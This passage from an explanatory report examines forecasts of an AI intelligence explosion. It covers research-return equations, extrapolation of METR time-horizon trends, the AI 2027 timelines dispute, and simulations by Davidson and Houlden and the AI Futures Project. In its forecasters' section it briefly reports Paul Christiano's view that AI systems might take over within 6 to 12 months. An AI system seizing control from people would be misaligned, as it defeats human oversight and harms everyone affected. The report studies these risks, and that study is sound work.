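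Hardware research can count toward the threshold even if AI does only part of it. In the simplest case, with σ at 1, AI that does 5 percent of the work adds 5 percent of the hardware returns. Jones's β of 0.2 for chip density implies an r of 5 if λ is 1, so 5 percent automation would add 0.25. Adding software's 0.7 gives 0.95, just short of the threshold of 1. If each doubling of the AI workforce also made the economy rich enough to buy 7 percent more chips, about a tenth of a doubling, the total would reach 1.05.

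Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress and found that automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept the argument but point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would limit progress.

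Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, compared with 65 percent for the loop of better chip technology and 80 percent for the loop of producing more chips. The high figure for production makes sense because a second factory can use the same designs as the first, so expanding production doesn't depend on finding ever harder ideas.

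However, the loops that seem most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest. Six years is only long enough to build a round or two of new chip factories, so an equation in which better chip designs immediately increase computing power will put the asymptote too early. Hardware and economic growth are better reasons to expect acceleration to last a long time than to expect it to be sudden.

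### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies most of these models, expects a slower takeoff because of what he calls weak links, the essential tasks that machines can't yet do. In a talk in May, he summed up the forecast in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) by saying that growth could "explode — but slowly".

Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with extreme cases. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and an infinite supply of it would raise output by 2 percent or less if σ is at most one half. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in half of all the work people do would raise output by less than a fifth if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, output would rise by nearly half.

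Their historical analysis suggests that most growth comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if existing machines had kept improving. So future growth depends mainly on the rate of automation, meaning how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks.

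If that share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in their model explodes when the rate of automation exceeds

(1 − σ) × (growth of the economy − growth of human productivity)

With σ at 0.3, economic growth at 3 percent a year and human productivity growth at 0.5 percent, the threshold is an automation rate of 1.75 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the private sector as a whole has automated at about 1.7 percent, just below the threshold, and they use 4 percent for an economy in which every machine improves as quickly as computers have. These rates are surprisingly low, since even at 4 percent a year the human share of tasks would still be two thirds of its starting size after a decade.

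Tadepalli's capability condition has the same form, but requires 29 percent a year because research staff at AI companies have grown far faster than the economy. In both models, if inputs had to grow quickly to sustain past progress, this suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, so automation has to move faster to compensate.

At 1.7 percent, growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. For about 75 years, growth is nearly the same whether people eventually do none of the tasks, a share that shrinks toward zero or a permanent 3 percent, although the long-run outcomes are completely different. At 4 percent, growth reaches about 10 percent a year by 2040 in the March version of the paper and 13 percent in Jones's talk. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

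Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when, a method they call heroic. Halving those estimates would cut the historical gap between how fast machines and people improved from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slower scenario is so close to the threshold that a small error could change the prediction of whether growth eventually explodes.

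The larger disagreement is about how fast AI will take over tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wider dispute to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Past automation, even of computers, may be a poor guide to a technology whose share of one company's research work rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months. AI research is mostly digital, while Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

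Those examples also show why slow economic growth is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. AI companies don't need to automate electricians or night nurses to automate their own research, so AI could pass important levels of capability while national output barely changed. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but hasten its dangers, since breaking one link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could do most other jobs.

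## Extrapolating a trend to a threshold date

All the models so far start from the idea that AI does research and research improves AI. Forecasters can also leave out this cause, fit a curve to past progress and read off the date when it crosses a threshold. They then don't need to know r or how well researchers can manage without extra chips, but the curve doesn't show when the trend will end.

### World population and the pace of history

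The best-known date of this kind is von Foerster's 13 November 2026, or 2026.87 as a decimal. It comes from the hyperbola that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to world population:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Li and colleagues trace singularities in growth models back at least to this 1960 fit.

The curve roughly matches past population, giving 0.8 billion people for 1800, 1.5 billion for 1900 and 2.8 billion for 1960, each a little below the true figure. For most of history, larger populations had grown at faster rates, perhaps because more people produce more inventions and inventions make it possible to feed more people. The AI loop has the same kind of feedback.

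On the curve, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, so it reaches 2.7 percent a year in 1990 and 10 percent in 2017. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, then fell as families had fewer children, and is now below 1 percent. But the population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. For about thirty years after the growth rate stopped rising, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was on course.

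The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber extrapolated the waiting times between events instead. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he listed turning points from the past 40,000 years and found that each interval was about half as long as the one before. This pattern puts great events 640, 320, 160 and 80 years before a limit date of about 2040. The intervals have a finite sum, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., so history seems to converge on that date.

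Schmidhuber also raised the main objection, that people remember recent events best. Suppose a historian lists one great event from the last 80 years, one from the 80 years before that, one from the previous 160, and so on. The intervals shrink even if great events happen at a steady rate, and they converge on roughly the date when the historian wrote the list. A historian in 1500 could have found the intervals converging on the sixteenth century. To test the pattern fairly, someone would have to fix the criteria for a great event before looking at the dates.

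### The time horizon as a trend

METR's time horizon is better suited to extrapolation because old and new AI systems attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
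| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period match partly because METR reused its old measurements of the earliest systems. For the period since 2023, the revised tasks give a doubling time a fifth shorter, although the AI systems are mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. In a research note, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the statistical analysis.

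Measurements are least reliable at the longest time horizons, where forecasters need them most. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours later, in May.

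The much longer tasks in METR's November update raised that limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading systems now have a horizon of about a work week and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

### Seven doublings to a work-year

Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, the limit of METR's earlier tasks, and the threshold is a work-year of about 2,000 hours. Seven doublings take the horizon from 16 to 2,048 hours. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches the threshold after 28 months.

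Now suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and the seventh just over two. If q is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, here 0.9, then

time for seven doublings = 4 × (1 − q^7) ÷ (1 − q)

This comes to 20.9 months. For infinitely many doublings, q^7 drops out and the time is 4 ÷ (1 − q), or 40 months.

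| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to a work-year | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 37.9 | never |
| The same | 28 | never |
| 5% shorter | 24.1 | 80 |
| 10% shorter | 20.9 | 40 |
| 20% shorter | 15.8 | 20 |

The assumed rate at which doubling times shrink affects the date of a finite horizon far less than the date of an infinite one. If one forecaster expects each doubling to take 5 percent less time than the last and another expects 20 percent, their dates for a one-work-year horizon differ by about eight months and their dates for an infinite horizon differ by five years.

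An average is also a poor summary of the date when the horizon becomes infinite. If every rate of shrinkage from 0 to 20 percent is equally likely, the average wait for an infinite horizon is infinite, because very slow shrinkage puts it centuries away. Across that range, the horizon still reaches a work-year after 16 to 28 months. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the research equation when r is certainly above 1 but may be only just above it. With one plausible range for r, the median wait for the asymptote is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten.

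With METR's November figures, the extrapolation starts at a time horizon of 40 hours, about 5.7 doublings short of a work-year. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work-year around August 2028. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it does so around March 2028.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. One part of its timelines forecast extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level of a "superhuman coder". This extrapolation gave substantial weight to a trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last.

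*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, objected that the assumed curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, so the starting point hardly matters. In the example above, if the horizon started at one second instead of 16 hours, AI would need nearly 16 extra doublings but would still reach a work-year after 36 months. With constant doublings of four months, it would take 91 months. Titotal also argued that the forecasters had given little justification for the curve's shape and that it fitted METR's past data poorly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections in a reply but still thought shrinking doubling times were plausible.

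Titotal was right about the starting point, and this mattered more in 2025 than it does now. The leading 80 percent horizon was then about 15 minutes, which is 13 doublings short of a work-year. At a constant four months each, those doublings take 52 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 30 months. The shape of the curve therefore changed the forecast by almost two years, compared with seven months when starting from 16 hours.

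Early results fell short of the steep curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, and another reader pointed out that AI 2027's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, 320 minutes for 50 percent success on METR's revised tasks. The usual ratio between 50 and 80 percent horizons implies an 80 percent horizon of roughly an hour. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress on their numerical predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent.

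Forecasters who extended the long-run exponential made the opposite error and predicted too little progress. In January, Cotra calculated that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours, but AI systems reached a horizon of a work week by November. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that figures published in March 2025 as a "continuation of trend" had also been too low.

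### How the AI Futures Model changed the method

The same group's AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding, instead of extrapolating the horizon directly to a date. It then simulates AI research to estimate when developers will have that much. The horizon's doubling time might shrink because longer tasks are only slightly harder or because AI speeds up the research, and the model treats these two causes separately.

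The forecasters still have to choose a threshold, and they use the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, and lowered the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These changes and new data moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

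A simple exponential shows how much such judgements matter. If the 80 percent horizon starts at two hours, a threshold of three work-years is 11.6 doublings away, which takes 64 months at the old pace. A threshold of one work-year is 10 doublings away, which takes 40 months at the new pace. Lowering the threshold accounts for at least six months of the 24-month difference, though the AI systems are the same in both calculations.

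In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider it a huge weakness of horizon extrapolation that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also note that disagreement about shrinking doubling times still leads to vastly different predictions. By August they had therefore added a forecast they liked better, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

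In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the predicted date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

The threshold is easier to interpret, and with so few doublings the shape of the curve matters less, but the current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Answers to an internal survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With the other estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder is 33 months away if the current uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

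Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating revenue and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. Since the same people chose the inputs for each method, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Whether doublings should keep shrinking

The AI 2027 forecast relied partly on the idea that each increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, but someone who can run a six-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a year-long one.

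A related argument is that fully general AI might have an infinite horizon, because it could match people on tasks of every length. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon remains finite on every date, so anyone who expects such AI should expect the doubling time to shrink eventually. But it might not shrink until horizons are already decades long, well after they have passed one work-year.

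METR's data give little support to the idea that each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the one before. Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Above half an hour, each doubling therefore adds about the same difficulty, at least up to the longest tasks in their data.

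If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, the recent acceleration is more impressive, because AI's time horizon should have grown fastest while crossing that range. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Growth sped up after AI had passed the 2-to-30-minute range, which suggests that the underlying progress had become faster.

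That speed-up may not continue. Developers have moved much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which works best where programs can check the answers, as in most of METR's tasks. Raising reinforcement learning's share of computing power from small to large can speed up progress only once. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow down. For doubling times to keep shrinking, AI's own contribution to research would have to more than make up for this.

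Progress on messier work also looks slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the true horizon were 1/33 of the extrapolated one but grew at the same rate, it would reach any threshold five doublings later, or about 18 months at the current pace.

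If the companies' internal figures are based on the time taken by employees who know the work well, familiarity could explain much of this gap, as the 5-fold to 18-fold difference in time between METR's contractors and its regular maintainers suggests. Familiarity wouldn't explain why, as Naam also reports, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. There is good evidence that doubling times on checkable tasks have become shorter, but only weak evidence that they will keep getting shorter.

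### Why early data fit several curves

METR compared curves using AI systems released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This was evidence against the trend soon reaching an asymptote, but a gradual shortening of the doubling time is harder to detect. If doublings start at four months and each is 10 percent shorter than the last, the first three take 10.8 months instead of 12. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months each.

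Individual horizons are noisier than the trend, because an error in a task's length affects every AI system that attempts it. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time fairly robust for this reason, with one possible exception. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. Such a bias could also create or hide a bend in the curve.

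A rough check with METR's figures shows how different curves can fit the same history. The time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to a work week in November 2026. That is 9.4 doublings in 44 months, although the two measurements come from different sets of tasks. If the latest doubling took 3.6 months and each was 10 percent shorter than the one before, the 9.4 doublings would have taken 55 months, which is too long. If each was 5 percent shorter, they would have taken 42 months, close to the actual 44.

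But a single drop in the doubling time in early 2025, from 5.7 months to 3.9, fits the data just as well. If each doubling keeps taking 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year after another 17 months and becomes infinite in 2032. If the doubling time dropped only once, reaching a work-year takes 22 months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

An S-shaped curve could also fit the data. If the horizon had a ceiling of 400 hours, AI would never reach a work-year. Yet on the standard S-curve, the growth rate at 40 hours would be only 10 percent below its original value, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4. METR's revision of its tasks changed the doubling time by more than that. METR doesn't fit such curves because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

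Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an observer needs to distinguish constant waiting times from shrinking ones. They make the test easier by assuming that the observer knows the initial pace and the exact rate of shrinkage to look for, and sees every step. If steps arrive at random and the error rate is 5 percent, their formula gives about 14 steps for shrinkage of 10 percent. If each step is a doubling of the horizon, the observer could distinguish the two patterns seven doublings after the horizon had passed a work-year, when more than three quarters of the time to the asymptote had gone. Real doublings may be more regular than the random steps, which would make the test quicker, but errors in measuring the horizon would make it slower.

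Direct evidence about the cause can change a forecast sooner. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

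## Simulating how long and how large a takeoff would be

Modellers can extrapolate trends to estimate when AI research will be automated, but this is little help in forecasting what happens afterwards. For that, they combine the feedback loop, its returns and its limits in one program and run it many times with different inputs.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates AI progress from the point when an AI company fully automates its research. In its scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Every system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold, while computing power stays fixed. The paper estimates how many years of AI progress, at the 2020 to 2024 pace, would then happen in one year.

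### Three inputs

The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress jumps on the first day. It is far below 900 because the new researchers share the old supply of chips and partly duplicate one another's work. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers in a survey guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, a fivefold overall speed-up means that software progress speeds up tenfold. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

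The second input is r, which here means the return to research labour alone. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They reach the median by starting from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 and making a series of adjustments, which raise it to 4 before lowering it to 1.2. Under these estimates, r has a roughly 60 percent chance of starting above its tipping value.

The last of the three is the distance to the limits of software. A person uses roughly 10^24 computations to learn from birth to adulthood, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human learning efficiency would then require a 10,000-fold improvement, or four tenfold steps. They widen this to two to six steps, then add four to ten more for better training data and for algorithms free of the brain's biological constraints. Effective compute has recently grown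 about tenfold a year, so they treat the total of 6 to 16 steps as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

### One run by hand

The program consists of four lines. Software doubles, the clock advances by the length of that doubling, and r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limit. The remaining line sets the length of the next doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

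This simulation applies Jones's research equation in steps, with a declining r. The median λ is 0.3, lower than in the earlier examples because this value accounts for fixed computing power.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They define a doubling as any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI workers, so their doubling time is shorter than most estimates for training efficiency. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes 11.4 days. The median distance of 11 years of AI progress corresponds to 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings at the recent pace. r starts at 1.2, so it falls by about 0.014 with each doubling.

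| Software doublings so far | r | Next doubling takes | Months since automation | Years of AI progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 8.9 days | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 113 days | 32 | 6.3 |

In the median run, progress accelerates for less than five months. It then slows, and by month 32 a doubling takes longer than it did before automation. The first year still contains about 4.4 years of AI progress. Most of this comes from the initial jump, since a constant eightfold speed-up would have produced four years' worth. Starting with r above 1 therefore makes little difference to the first year of this run.

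The next table changes one input at a time to the end of its range and leaves the others at their medians. It shows how many years of AI progress fit into the first year.

| Input | Range | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| λ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

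With r at 3.6, software reaches its limit in about eight months, so all 11 available years of progress occur within the first year. The first-year gain then depends heavily on how far away the limit is. A limit 6 years of progress away would cap the gain at 6 years, while one 16 years away would allow nearly 16.

### The resulting probabilities

Davidson and Houlden then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, over and over, and counted the outcomes.

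| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden trust these results to at most one significant figure. They conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times, but won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm. Thirty years of progress would require thirty tenfold improvements in software, nearly twice their highest estimate of what is possible.

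Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants. In one, developers have to use part of each software gain to shorten training runs. This barely changes the results, because developers can also lengthen their runs again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before fully automating it. Because this simulation starts earlier, they gave it a higher r and more room for improvement. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only to 59 percent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent. The probability of a moderate explosion is therefore much less sensitive to such choices than the probability of an extreme one.

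### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts in the present instead of on the day of full automation, and it includes growth in computing power. The first of its three stages ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with a superhuman AI researcher. This AI matches the best human researchers at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, so human researchers are no longer needed. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

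Progress in the later stages depends mainly on research taste. Once AI writes all the code, a company can implement far more experiments than its chips can run, so better taste helps more than better coding. In the August version, Lifland and colleagues mostly assume that a top human researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as a median one. The model extends this pattern beyond human ability. If an AI researcher's lead over the best human were twice the gap between the best and the median, it would get 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as much from each experiment as the median human. This extension is a guess because nobody has observed a researcher that good.

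The third stage accelerates without more chips only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters disagree about how quickly taste will improve. Their medians on the model's scale are 3 for Kokotajlo, 2.69 for Halstead and 2.3 for Lifland. In August, Lifland raised that last figure from 2.1 after seeing early results from tests of AI systems' taste.

The simulated takeoffs range from ones that take a few months to ones that stall until more computing power arrives. With Lifland's inputs, the original version of the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 percent chance that it would follow within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take time to build up,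 so they add more to the three-year estimate.

In August the forecasters began simulating the training run of the leading AI model, and this change made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower. Halstead also made two adjustments by hand. The first caps the length of many simulated takeoffs, sometimes at as little as two years, to allow for faster chip production. The second sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

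When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts can depend on different inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one input to the original version of the forecasters' model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input became much less important when the forecasters later switched to coding uplift. METR's alternative has fewer inputs, but it does not treat taste and engineering as separate skills, so it forecasts only when automation happens, not how fast progress would be afterwards.

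In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. For their latest results, the forecasters kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, and AI's taste had usually reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates were later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of those simulations.

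Discarding simulations in this way is sound if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. Here so few simulations remained that an error in the model itself is a serious possibility. The forecasters looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler methods gave them somewhat later dates, mostly between July 2027 and mid-2028.

### Random discoveries

Once Davidson and Houlden's program has drawn its inputs, the rest of the run is fixed, but real discoveries arrive irregularly. In Li and colleagues' random version of Jones's equation, the tipping value of r is still 1, because random timing cannot make an infinite total waiting time finite. The asymptote can, however, fall anywhere in a range of dates, and the range is wider when discoveries are larger. The table extends the earlier example, in which the smooth equation gives 16.7 months.

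| Each discovery improves A by | Average wait for the asymptote | Range in nine runs out of ten | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress depends on a few large discoveries, the average wait is longer but a very early asymptote is also more likely.

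As the asymptote approaches, the forecast of its date becomes more precise in absolute terms, but the uncertainty stays the same as a proportion of the time left. This is because the process repeats after each discovery, with every future wait shortened by the same factor. If each discovery doubles A and the next is due in a month on average, the asymptote is most likely between 2.1 and 7.1 months away. If the next is due in a week, the range is 15 to 50 days. In both cases the upper figure is 3.3 times the lower one, even for an observer who knows every parameter exactly.

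Suppose a safety measure takes a year to put in place and needs a 95 percent chance of being ready before the asymptote. Li and colleagues calculate that work on it has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The worked example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, when beginning work would already be too late.

Uncertainty about r has a larger effect, because the average wait is infinite if r can be arbitrarily close to 1. With the range for r that Li and colleagues use, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7 ÷ t when t is large. Raising the cap on waits from 10 years to 100 therefore adds about 20 months to the average, and raising it to 1,000 years adds another 20. Since the average keeps growing with the cap, a forecaster should report the median and a range instead.

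In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, luck affects how long progress takes less than the inputs do. If every doubling in the median run were a single discovery arriving at random, three years of progress would take 7.3 months on average, typically varying by a month and a half in either direction. Lowering the initial speed-up from 8 to 2 would make the same progress take more than two years.

### Guesses as inputs

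In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's work, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader's main example was the estimate that a learning algorithm might be 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain's. The reader said that the paper didn't show why the upper figure should not be 300 or 3 million, and that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking a handful of researchers to guess. The reader worried that a simulation and a long technical paper would lead people to assume the forecast rested on much more evidence than it did.

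Davidson answered that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because it considers each input from several angles. Dropping the simulation would have hidden the guesses without removing them, and would have kept other people from trying their own numbers. But Davidson accepted that the figure for learning algorithms was especially poorly supported, and that the range for the limits should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Davidson also added warnings about guesswork and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as showing how big the explosion would be.

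The objection weakens some of the results more than others. Raising the top of the disputed range from 30 to 3 million would add five orders of magnitude to the distance, but would move the median run only from 4.4 years of progress to 5.2. The 57 percent is mostly a judgement about the initial speed-up and r, for which there is at least some data. The 18 percent chance of ten years' progress in one is less secure, because it depends on returns staying high until software is close to a distant limit, and nobody knows how to estimate that limit.

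### Where forecasters disagree

People who use the same program can reach very different dates. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90 percent confident it would arrive were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

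In November, the group moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other forecasts that changed after METR's report in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano now expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

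Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcast host, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was that AI went from struggling with school math competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel argues that AI's persistence on well-defined problems will be worth even more to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, which AI has rarely supplied.

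AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that AI can find ideas when it can check them. It is weaker evidence about the initial speed-up, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training method may take a large share of a company's chips. Ege Erdil has a similar doubt about fixed computing power. In his debate with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

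Davidson and Houlden note that in 2025 Erdil and a co-author doubted that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a tenfold limit would be one year of progress away instead of eleven. Even the highest initial speed-up could then add only one year's worth of progress, and further progress would require more chips.

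## Judging from present data whether the loop sustains itself

An AI company has passed the tipping threshold if its progress would keep accelerating after it stopped hiring researchers and buying chips. No company has tried this, so observers have to judge from how much of the research AI does and how much faster progress has become. Both can be high at a company that is still below the threshold.

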